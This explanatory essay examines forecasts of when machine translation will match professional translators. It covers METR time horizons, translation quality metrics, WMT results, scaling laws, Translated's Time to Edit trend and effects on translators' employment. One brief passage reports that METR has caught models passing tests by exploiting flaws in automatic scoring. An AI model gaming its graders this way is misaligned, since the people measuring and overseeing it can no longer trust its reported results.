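METR's time horizon lets a forecaster leave out computing power. METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each one. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. If the horizon is H₀ today and a job requires a horizon of H\*, the wait is T × log₂(H\*/H₀), where T is the horizon's doubling time. This has the same form as the formula for computing power, but it avoids premise 3 because the forecaster doesn't have to convert operations into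 ability.

METR's estimate that AI time horizons double every seven months covers 2019 to 2025, and later estimates are shorter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. A later correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of a little over four months from METR's stricter 80% horizons.

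*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecast of this kind that Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Her central forecast was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra soon raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100.

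The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, in 15 months if it doubles every four months, or in 27 months if it doubles every seven. Even at four months per doubling, the uncertainty about the starting point alone gives a range of 5 to 20 months.

The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had often guessed the human time for the long tasks instead of measuring it. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It may therefore be impossible to score Cotra's forecast properly.

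Many jobs also require a success rate above 50%. A model given three independent tasks at its 50% horizon would complete all three only one time in eight. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long and doubles every four months, it would take about nine months to reach the current 50% horizon. Reaching that length with 99% reliability would take longer still.

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of doing the task, and METR has caught models doing this. Counting such a run as a success may make the horizon too long, while counting it as a failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have managed the task without the exploit. With only 19 long tasks, changing the result on two of them moves the success rate on those tasks by more than ten percentage points.

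The largest weakness is the choice of tasks. METR's set consists of software work, much of which a computer can check, and Planned Obsolescence reports that models do even better on tasks with very precise specifications. Length may also stop being a good measure of difficulty, because a team can divide a month-long project into smaller jobs in a way that isn't useful for an hour of debugging. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a project well can itself take months. Length is an even poorer guide for translation, since a 500-page book takes a person months but consists largely of passages that take minutes.

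Extrapolating ability also depends on premise 2. Growth in computing power is one reason time horizons have lengthened, so a chip shortage could slow the trend without any warning in METR's data.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The problems with these forecasts don't make slow progress more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasters who predicted MMLU scores in 2021 also underestimated progress, as did Cotra in January 2026, even though she works at the organisation that measures time horizons.

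AI can improve on benchmarks more easily than at most jobs, so an expert could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about the economy. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could translate as well as a professional many years before it met that standard.

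## How translation quality is measured and what has improved it

Premise 4 of the forecast is that more computing power improves performance on the task in question. Testing this for translation requires a measure of quality, and the usual measures are all incomplete.

### Scoring one sentence

Suppose two systems translate the French sentence "Le médecin a dit à Marie de ne pas prendre ce médicament." A human translator's reference version is "The doctor told Marie not to take this medicine." One system produces "The doctor told Marie to take this medicine," which is dangerously wrong. The other produces "The physician told Marie to avoid that drug," which is fine.

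BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, measures how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference. All 8 words of the wrong translation appear there, along with 6 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.69. BLEU multiplies this by a penalty of 0.88 because the translation is shorter than the reference, which gives 0.61, usually reported as 61 out of 100. The good translation shares no run of three words with the reference, so it scores zero. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which averages out some of these accidents, but the score still depends on similar wording rather than the same meaning.

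COMET, from 2020, is a neural network trained on translations that people have rated. It takes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. It can therefore give credit for "physician" where the reference has "doctor", but its mistakes are harder to predict than BLEU's. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, put deliberate errors into references and checked whether metrics of both kinds detected them. When the reference contained the wrong name, even the two most robust metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, scored the translation higher than with the correct reference in 27% and 23% of cases respectively. When the researchers ranked nine translation systems, wrong names also reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

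With MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional marks each error and records its type and severity. A common weighting counts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The missing "not" would be a major error, and the good translation would probably have no errors at all. MQM is slow and expensive, and adding up errors doesn't show how well a text reads. It also gives the missing "not" the same weight as a major error that could never hurt anyone. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main competition and now mostly uses a quicker method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as minor or major, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. (Like Time to Edit, neither method needs a reference translation.)

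### Telling good translations apart

Automatic metrics are fairly good at ranking systems that differ widely in quality. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) ranked 30 systems from the 2026 competition by their overlap with a human reference, which put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order as human judges did. But on single passages from the 2025 competition, three leading metrics matched human judgments of which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these metrics, a version of XCOMET, marked nearly seven errors per paragraph where a human annotator marked fewer than one.

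Errors in automatic metrics matter more as systems improve. To build a set of machine-made references, Kanojia and colleagues generated translations with seven models and used the metric MetricX to choose among them. On average, MetricX scores were higher for TranslateGemma, an open translation model with 27 billion parameters, than for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But when the chosen translation came from one of the smaller open models, human judges scored it 14 to 17 points below translations of the same passages by six strong systems. These were passages on which the small models had received the highest MetricX ratings, so the gap probably exaggerates how weak they are elsewhere. Still, a forecaster who relied on MetricX would have thought that a small model had caught up with the largest ones.

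### Microsoft's parity claim

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for the machine's translations and for a person's. Their system met that definition when bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. Fantinuoli (2025), in *Interpreting without intelligence*, notes that translators and interpreters have expressed strong reservations about such claims. Two research groups tested Microsoft's claim within the year.

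Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the machine and human versions, both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. The translators had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human versions when judging documents. For example, suppose the sentence about Marie is followed by "Il était trop fort", which can mean "It was too strong" or "He was too strong". After a sentence about a medicine, a reader would expect "It", but a judge who saw only "Il était trop fort" would have no reason to mark "He" as an error.

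Toral and colleagues examined the test set, in which about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also distinguished more clearly between the machine and human translations than non-experts did.

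Crowd workers had therefore rated the Microsoft system's output as equal to a human translation, but they judged isolated sentences on a test that was partly too easy. The result was a real advance, but much narrower than the paper's title suggested. WMT now uses texts originally written in the source language, and annotators judge each passage in the context of its document.

The choice of judge still affects the result. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers ranked human translations lower when they departed from the reference, and favoured literal machine translations. An automatic judge based on a language model may have a similar bias. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by the same three researchers as REBEAL, used such a judge on the 2026 competition. Machine translations corrected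 by a person got an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations written from scratch by a person came 13th on average, although they came first in the human ratings. The judge may have ranked the corrected translations highly because they were polished, or it may have penalised the human translators for moving away from the structure of the source.

### What computing power added to each advance

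Until 2016, the main online services translated phrase by phrase, using large tables of phrases and their likely equivalents. Google then switched to a neural network that processed the sentence as a whole. By Google's account, this reduced errors by an average of about 60%, as judged by people comparing translations of simple, isolated sentences. The new system needed nearly 900 times as much training compute as Seq2Seq had two years earlier. But Google had changed the method as well as the amount of computing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each.

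The transformer achieved better results with less compute. According to the paper that introduced it in 2017, it scored higher than Google's 2016 research model on a standard English-to-French test, with about a sixth of the training compute. OpenAI compared it with the older Seq2Seq in 2020. By then, as *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* relates, a transformer had surpassed Seq2Seq's English-to-French score with 61 times less compute, three years after Seq2Seq. A 61-fold saving is 5.9 halvings, or one about every six months. (The full training runs of the two systems used similar amounts of compute by OpenAI's earlier estimates, but the transformer's run ended with a much better score.)

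If computing power had doubled every eight months over those three years, it would have grown 23-fold. Better methods therefore did more for this result than the claimed growth in computing power would have. The six-month rate is a poor basis for extrapolation, though, because it comes from two systems and most of the saving came from one change of design. Extending it from 2017 to 2026 would imply that the compute needed fell by another factor of about 260,000. The saving was also catch-up progress, since another system had already reached the result.

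Multilingual models brought the next gain. A single network learns many languages at once, so it can use what it has learned from Spanish when it translates Galician. In 2019 Google researchers described a model trained on 103 languages and more than 25 billion sentence pairs. Languages with little data improved the most, while those with plenty could get worse because all the languages had to share a limited number of parameters. More computing power helped by allowing larger models, which reduced this problem and made room for more languages. In 2022 Meta extended the approach to 200 languages in its No Language Left Behind project and reported BLEU scores 44% higher than the previous best. Scale alone can't explain this improvement, because Meta had also collected a great deal of new text.

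Large language models learn to translate mainly from general text, without a separate translation system, and have overtaken the dedicated services. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task in that year's competition. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* argued in 2020 that the $43 billion translation market could by itself justify training runs costing more than $1 billion. In practice, translation didn't have to justify the cost alone, because developers could spread it over the models' other uses.

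GPT-4 took about 3,000 times as much training compute as Google's 2016 system. It also learned from far more text and could work on a whole document at once, which addressed the weakness Läubli and colleagues had found. Language models can also follow a client's glossary or use a formal tone on request. WMT (2026) announced that failing to follow such instructions would count as a translation error. Computing power made these models possible, but the competition results don't show how good a model trained on the same text with much less compute would be.

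Developers can also spend more compute on each translation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompted language models to write and refine a series of candidates. Models then compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best. The compute needed rises quickly, since ten candidates require 45 comparisons. In a trial on the 2025 test, voting in pairs clearly beat scoring each candidate separately. In the 2026 human ratings, the entry still scored about two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro when each is compared with the same third system. This gap doesn't show how much the extra compute helped, because the result also depends on which models produced the candidates.

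### Scaling laws for translation

Some researchers have measured the effect of scale on translation directly. Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers of different sizes to translate. Their models had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The loss followed

loss = A × E^(−p) × D^(−q) + L₀

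where E and D are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder, L₀ is a floor, and the other constants come from the fit. The exponents p and q differed, so the total size of a model wasn't enough to predict its loss.

They then checked whether a lower loss meant better translations, and found that it depended on which side of the test pair was written first. BLEU improved along with the loss when the source was a translation of the target, but when the source was the original text, BLEU stopped improving beyond a certain model size even though the loss kept falling. The second case is the one that matters in practice, because people usually want translations of texts originally written in the source language. Part of the plateau may come from BLEU itself, which can't give a translation a higher score for being better than the reference.

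Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, found a simpler pattern. Loss fell as a power of both model size and the amount of training data, and BLEU depended on loss roughly as

BLEU = C × e^(−k × loss)

BLEU has a ceiling if the loss has a floor. In an invented example where the ceiling is 50, k is 1 and the loss is 0.4 above its floor, BLEU is 33.5. Halving the distance to the floor three times raises BLEU to 40.9, then 45.2, then 47.6. If translation models followed the corrected Chinchilla formula, each halving would take 5.6 doublings of compute, or almost four years at eight months per doubling. The gain would shrink from more than 7 points for the first halving to less than 3 for the third.

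Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, studied a method closer to current practice. They pre-trained models on general text, then trained them further on examples of translation. If the general text suited the language pair, BLEU and COMET scores improved steadily with more of it, and a formula based on the logarithm of the amount of text predicted the scores well. If the text suited the pair less well, the scores could fluctuate or fall while the loss kept improving. When there were enough translation examples, more general text made little difference.

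These studies support premise 4 within limits. A developer who trains a larger model of the same kind on suitable data can expect better translations and roughly predict the improvement. But each additional point requires more compute than the last, and loss can become misleading at the stage where people want to know whether the machine translates as well as a professional. None of the three studies covers the leading language models of 2026.

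### Machines against human translators

WMT often has annotators score the human reference along with the systems' translations, without treating it as the correct answer. The table shows Kim and colleagues' findings from three years of WMT's MQM ratings. The English–German test had two human references in both 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference passages with an error |
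|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
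| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The human reference translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The one that didn't come first in 2023 was probably a poor translation, so "better than a human" can mean better than one person's bad work. Poor translation is a less convincing explanation for English–Spanish in 2024, where the reference had the fewest errors in the table and still came eighth. In English–German, the only pair tested in all three years, the references fell from the top of the ranking to the middle. The texts and translators also changed, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much the systems improved.

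Results were similar across the wider WMT competition, which groups the best entries when their human scores are too close to separate reliably. In 2024 the human reference was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024). In 2025 the reference was in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The organisers chose harder texts for 2025, so an easy test doesn't explain the systems' success.

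Human judges also corrected a misleading automatic result in 2025. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, yet people scored it considerably below the leaders. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations. Such a system partly selects for whatever the metric overrates. For 2026, WMT stopped publishing preliminary automatic rankings.

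Speech was the hardest kind of text in 2025, probably because the systems often worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The human translators who produced the Ukrainian and German references for Czech speech had a better source, because people had first corrected the transcripts using the videos. Literary text was the easiest, but this is weak evidence about novels in general, because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site and the organisers had selected difficult texts only for news, speech and social media.

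Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results from the released human ratings, so their figures are not the official ranking. Human translation from scratch ranked first of 44 entries. Human-corrected machine translation ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. Counting documents equally gives speech much more weight, because each spoken document was a single passage while a software document could have up to 37.

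The human translators ranked first, but this doesn't prove that they beat the machines, because human translations were available for only 6 of the 16 language pairs, and annotators rated different passages for different entries. Humans and machines can be roughly compared through the researchers' own entry, which they had assembled from machine translations. The human translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than this entry on the passages they had in common. Six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 5.9 points higher than it. Counted by document, the margins were 11.3 and 11.4 points. The two comparisons covered different passages and languages, but the figures suggest that the strongest systems and the human translators were about level overall.

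That average seems to combine very different results for different kinds of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshots. The translations from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 82.8 on everything else. Again the samples differ, but the machine was probably ahead on plain text and behind when the meaning depended on something outside the text. A larger model would still have to infer the speaker's words from the same faulty transcript. One team tried to avoid this in a 2026 paper titled "Translating the Video, Not the Transcript", listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

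### Languages with little text

The scaling laws show why computing power helps some languages less than others. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing model size does not reduce the penalty for limited data. With the corrected exponent of 0.37, a language with a thousandth as much text as another has a data penalty about 13 times as large. Halving that penalty takes 6.5 times as much text, which may not exist. This calculation treats each language separately, so it overstates the problem for a multilingual model that can learn from related languages.

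Learning from related languages can also lead a system to translate into the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues first selected translations by combining the rankings of two automatic metrics. For Belarusian, 63 of the 198 documents they selected were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. For Kazakh it was 54, nearly all of them Russian, and for Armenian it was 14. Most were fluent, and the metrics had scored them above translations in the correct language. Kazakh isn't related to Russian, and Armenian doesn't share Russian's alphabet, but all three languages have a neighbour with far more training data.

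The shortage of text affected the strongest systems less uniformly. By the same recalculation, the six systems averaged about 82 points for both Kazakh and Armenian, roughly their score for Russian. For Belarusian they averaged about 77, compared with 85 for Ukrainian, a close relative. Different annotators rate each language, so small differences between these scores mean little. But the scores suggest that the largest models have mostly overcome the shortage for some languages and not for others.

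WMT added some much smaller languages in 2026, including Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Several teams used dictionaries and grammar. One entry for Northern Sámi combined existing dictionaries and adapted translation rules, a method older than neural translation. Another gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge, and a third described its work on Ladin and Ligurian as "learning the limits" of adapting language models. These teams evidently didn't expect a larger general model to be enough, though the titles of their papers don't show how well their methods worked.

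Progress in such languages is also harder to measure. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues worked on had no human reference translations, and automatic metrics are least reliable where there are few ratings to train them on. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that the languages usually chosen for multilingual tests lead researchers to overestimate how well language models handle languages with little text. A forecast based on average results for the usual test languages would therefore probably be too early for many other languages.

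## Predicting when machines will translate as well as people

The best-documented forecast of when machines will match human translators comes from Translated, a company in Rome that sells both human and machine translation. It bases the forecast on Time to Edit, the number of seconds per word that professionals spend checking and correcting a machine's translation, rather than on test scores.

### The measure and the forecast

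The company Translated collected more than 2 billion edits made in Matecat, its editing program, by 136,000 freelancers chosen for their performance. The machine translations they edited came from Google's phrase-based system in 2015 and 2016, then from Google's neural system, and after 2018 increasingly from Translated's own ModernMT.

The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by the end of 2022, according to The Next Web's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). At that rate, it would reach one second in around five years. Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, expected machines to match top professionals within the decade, at least in the ten leading languages and for texts of average complexity. He said it might never happen for some rare languages. In MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, he also said the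 last part might take longer because progress could get harder.

The trend was nearly a straight line, which surprised Translated. Its researchers had expected progress to slow near the goal, and to see a sudden drop whenever a better kind of model arrived. The company thinks the gains were spread out because translators switched to new systems at different times. If so, the line partly reflects how quickly translators adopt new tools, and a sudden improvement in the technology could take a year or more to show up in it.

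The sample is also selective. Translated kept only jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It removed sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, and jobs from large customers, where customised systems do far better than average. It also removed every sentence that needed no edits. Suppose 60 of 100 equally long sentences need editing, at 2 seconds per word, and the other 40 take 1 second per word to check. The true average is 1.6 seconds per word, but the published figure would be 2. As machines improve, more sentences need no edits and are removed, leaving the harder ones, so Time to Edit may understate progress.

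The same exclusion makes the one-second target harder to reach. One second is the time needed to check a flawless translation, but every sentence in the sample also needs at least one correction. The average time for these sentences should therefore stay somewhat above one second, however good the machines become.

### Why the doubling time cancels out

Someone who believes that computing power doubles every eight months could turn this trend into a forecast. Computing power would have doubled 10.5 times in the seven years from 2015 to 2022, while Time to Edit fell by 1.5 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per doubling. At that rate, Time to Edit would fall by another second after seven more doublings, or 56 months from the end of 2022, in August 2027.

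Using any other doubling time gives the same predicted date. The table shows the calculation with 5.2 months, the measured doubling time for the training compute of leading language models, and with two years, which Translated assumed.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings from 2015 to 2022 | Seconds gained per doubling | Doublings still needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 16.2 | 0.09 | 10.8 | 56 months |
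| 8 months | 10.5 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 56 months |
| 24 months | 3.5 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 56 months |

A shorter doubling time puts more doublings into the past, which makes each one worth less, so the forecast needs more of them. The wait is simply the remaining second divided by the past rate of improvement:

1 second ÷ (1.5 seconds / 7 years) = 4.7 years

Computing power appears nowhere in this formula. As with the trend in benchmark scores, it acts only as a clock while it grows steadily.

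### If computing power slows or the line flattens

If the doubling time were eight months and then lengthened to 16, the effect on the predicted date would depend on when it lengthened and how much of the progress came from computing power. In the table, any other causes of progress, such as better methods and data, are assumed to continue at their old pace.

| Share of progress due to computing power | Slowdown from January 2023 | Slowdown from January 2027 |
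|---|---|---|
| All | April 2032 | April 2028 |
| Half | March 2029 | November 2027 |
| None | August 2027 | August 2027 |

If computing power caused all the progress, a slowdown at the start would have delayed the date by more than four and a half years. A slowdown that begins in 2027 would delay it by eight months at most, because on the straight line only one of the seven doublings would remain by then.

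A change in the shape of the trend would matter much more. Suppose the total consists of one second of reading, which never shrinks, and some correction time, which shrinks by the same percentage each year. Correction time then fell from 2.5 seconds in 2015 to 1 second in 2022, and it halves every 5.3 years. With t as the number of years since the end of 2022,

Time to Edit = 1 + 0.4^(t/7)

This curve reaches 1.5 seconds in spring 2028, 1.25 in the summer of 2033 and 1.1 in the summer of 2040, but never quite reaches 1. Between 2015 and 2022, it stays within 0.2 seconds of a straight line with the same endpoints. Translated may have enough data to tell the curve from the line, but outsiders who know only the rounded endpoints can't.

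By the end of 2026, however, the straight line would fall to 1.1 seconds and the curve only to 1.6, so a single new measurement from Translated could show which is more accurate.

### What Translated has published since

Translated became more optimistic when it launched a new translation model, Lara, in November 2024. Trombetti told the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that Lara would match human performance the following year and even reach one second per word. The company's expected date was the end of 2025.

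This forecast relied partly on a different measure, the number of errors per 1,000 words. According to Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024), Lara made 2.4. Il Sole 24 Ore gave 4.6 for an average translator and 1 for a perfect one, so by the company's count Lara already made fewer errors than the average professional. But in 2022 the company wrote that a machine translation still had about 10 errors per 1,000 words after a top translator had reviewed it, which is hard to reconcile with the later numbers. The later comparison with professionals used chats, reviews and product descriptions, which may partly explain the difference.

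Translated had trained Lara with 1.2 million GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and planned to use 20 million in 2025, nearly 17 times as many. If the chips were similar, that is about four doublings of computing power. At 0.43 seconds per doubling, the rate implied by the company's two-year assumption, four doublings would have cut Time to Edit by 1.7 seconds, more than enough to reach the target. It is unclear whether the company used all those hours. Even if it did, the calculation is unreliable because the 0.43 seconds also includes the effect of two years of better data and methods, which more computing power alone would not provide.

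By the end of 2025, no one had announced that Lara had reached a Time to Edit of one second. That December, Translated published *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), which argued that translation exposes structural limits in current AI designs. In March 2026, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) still put Time to Edit at about two seconds. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), from July, claims the largest improvement yet between two versions of Lara but gives no Time to Edit. Another company page, *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, online in September 2026, describes the goal as something "we are rapidly approaching".

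The 2025 forecast appears to have failed, but the original one, for 2027 or 2028, could still come true. The lack of a new value doesn't prove that progress stalled, but a company that sells translation would have had good reason to announce reaching one second.

Its other results suggest that machine translation did improve. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, from around the time of Lara's launch, three professionals judged each translation. At least two of them accepted 65% of Lara's translations and 54% to 58% of its rivals'. In a 2026 test described in *The world’s most reliable AI translator*, the figure was 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and 66% for Google Translate. The tests used different texts and languages, so they give only a rough estimate of the gain. Without human translations judged in the same way, nobody can say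 how far 80% is from a professional's score.

In an outside evaluation in 2025, Intento, a company that compares translation systems, tested 46 of them in 11 language pairs and found almost no gap between the best ones and human translators in most pairs. *Are You Ready for the Translation Singularity?* (2026), a blog post from the rival seller MachineTranslation.com, reports this result and says it applies to standard text. Specialised and literary texts were still harder, and quality varied most in Ukrainian. This broadly agrees with the WMT competition, where the strongest systems and human translators have been about equal on average. Machines can therefore match people when finished translations are compared, even while their drafts still take longer to check than a colleague's flawless work.

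### Forecasts on other grounds

In 2016, AI Impacts and its academic partners asked several hundred AI researchers when machines would translate about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual person. The median answer was 2024. The researchers gave their own judgements and were not asked to derive a date from computing power. For ordinary text in widely used languages, the forecast looks correct, since machines were already competing with professionals at WMT in 2024. Machines may have passed untrained bilinguals much earlier, but WMT doesn't make that comparison.

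A bolder claim appeared in December 2024 in *Translators Tipped to be Replaced by AI Within Three Years* (2024), an Economist article reprinted by the Australian Financial Review. It describes a contest that Unbabel, Vasco Pedro's Lisbon start-up, held between its latest AI model and its human translators. Until he saw the results, Pedro had believed that machines would always need some human help to match professionals. Like Translated, Unbabel has a commercial interest in whether machines can do so. The three years end in December 2027, so this forecast is also still open. Because the contest only compared translations, it could not show that translators would lose their jobs, as the headline suggests.

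Translators' own publications have also used arguments from accelerating technology. In *Future Tense* (2020), published by the American Translators Association, the machine translation specialist Jay Marciano cited Ray Kurzweil's idea that the rate of technological progress doubles every ten years. Progress in the 2020s would then be 32 times as fast as in the 1970s. Marciano did not defend the idea, and used it mainly to convey how fast things were changing. Doubling every ten years is also much slower than doubling every eight months, which would mean growth of about 33,000 times in a decade.

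Marciano predicted that by 2030 a translator from 2020 would hardly recognise the job's daily work, but he did not say when machines would translate as well as people. The spread of post-editing since 2020 supports his prediction, but the prediction does not depend on the rate he borrowed from Kurzweil.

### From better translations to fewer jobs

Time to Edit can also help distinguish a forecast of translation quality from a forecast of how much editing work will remain. A translator edits about 1,000 words an hour at 3.5 seconds per word, 1,800 at 2 seconds, and 3,600 at 1 second. Going from 3.5 seconds to 1 would cut editing hours by 71% if demand stayed the same, but leave them unchanged if demand grew 3.5-fold.

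In a 2022 announcement, Translated predicted that requests for professional translation would grow tenfold. Time to Edit was already about 2 seconds per word, so even if it fell to one second, translators would spend five times as many hours on editing. The company also claimed that its use of machine translation had raised translators' earnings by 25% on average, because it paid them for words the machine had processed as well as those they translated themselves. There is little sign of tenfold growth in the wider market. The MachineTranslation.com post cites a CSA Research estimate that sales of language services fell from $52.0 billion in 2022 to $49.7 billion in 2023, though the number of words may still have grown, since prices were also falling.

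The number of translators and interpreters in the United States grew by 49% from 2008 to 2018 and by another 11% from 2020 to 2023, according to Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a 2024 report from NPR's Planet Money. Google introduced neural translation midway through these years, so a large improvement in machine translation quality did not cause employment to collapse.

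Machine translation may still have slowed the growth in translator jobs. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford University compared American regions between 2010 and 2023 and found that these jobs grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Frey told CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026) that there would have been about 28,000 more of them without machine translation. He did not call this mass displacement, but thought displacement was very likely to come. The data end in 2023, before language models had much time to affect the profession.

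More recent reports are gloomier, though many describe only one person or employer. CNN's *Like digging ‘your own professional grave’* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, in which more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said they had lost income. Timothy McKeon, who translated into Irish for European Union institutions, told CNN that he had lost about 70% of his income. HK01's *翻譯員遭AI搶飯碗收入暴跌70% 業者揭潤飾文稿真相* quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, as saying that the fund has cut its translators and interpreters from 200 to 50.

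Figures from China show that the number of translators can hold steady while their work changes. In *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"), the journalist Fan Wenyang (樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing. Citing a 2026 industry report, Peng said that companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40% by post-editing machine output. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the number of people working in translation was growing by 0.9% a year and had reached about 6.9 million. Peng warned that the output figure leaves out AI translation sold by technology companies, so customers may have moved their spending rather than reduced it.

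Pay seems to have fallen further than employment. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), draws on interviews with four translators and gives the usual rate as 150 to 200 yuan per 1,000 characters, down from 350 to 500. The older rate was for high-end work, so the fall for ordinary jobs was probably smaller. Some jobs now pay only 30 to 40 yuan. Agencies have also switched to having translators check AI drafts, which pays less but often takes nearly as much work.

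The American figures show less damage to pay. The median was $57,090 a year in 2023, above the median for all workers. But the economist Daron Acemoglu told Planet Money that most translators would probably earn less, because AI increases the supply of translation and so lowers its price.

Post-editing doesn't always save time. The researcher Terribile found only a weak link between how much linguists changed a machine translation and how fast they worked. Some agencies base pay on the number of characters changed, so a translator who spends ten minutes finding one wrong word may earn very little for it. Post-editing has also changed the job itself. A critic writes in *Are Translators Necessary?* (Latin American Literature Today, 2025) that jobs translating whole texts are becoming scarcer and less satisfying.

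### Where people still pay for translators

If customers cared only about quality, they would already have switched to machines for many texts. By Translated's own count, its Lara system makes about 24 errors per 10,000 words, while an average professional translator makes 46. But the count doesn't show how harmful each error is, and a customer may also need someone who can explain the translation and take responsibility for it.

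Some of this demand comes from civil rights legislation, which requires American courts and schools to provide language services, as Planet Money explains. A bill in Wisconsin would let courts use AI translation in civil and criminal cases, according to CNN Portugal, though opponents had blocked it by early 2026.

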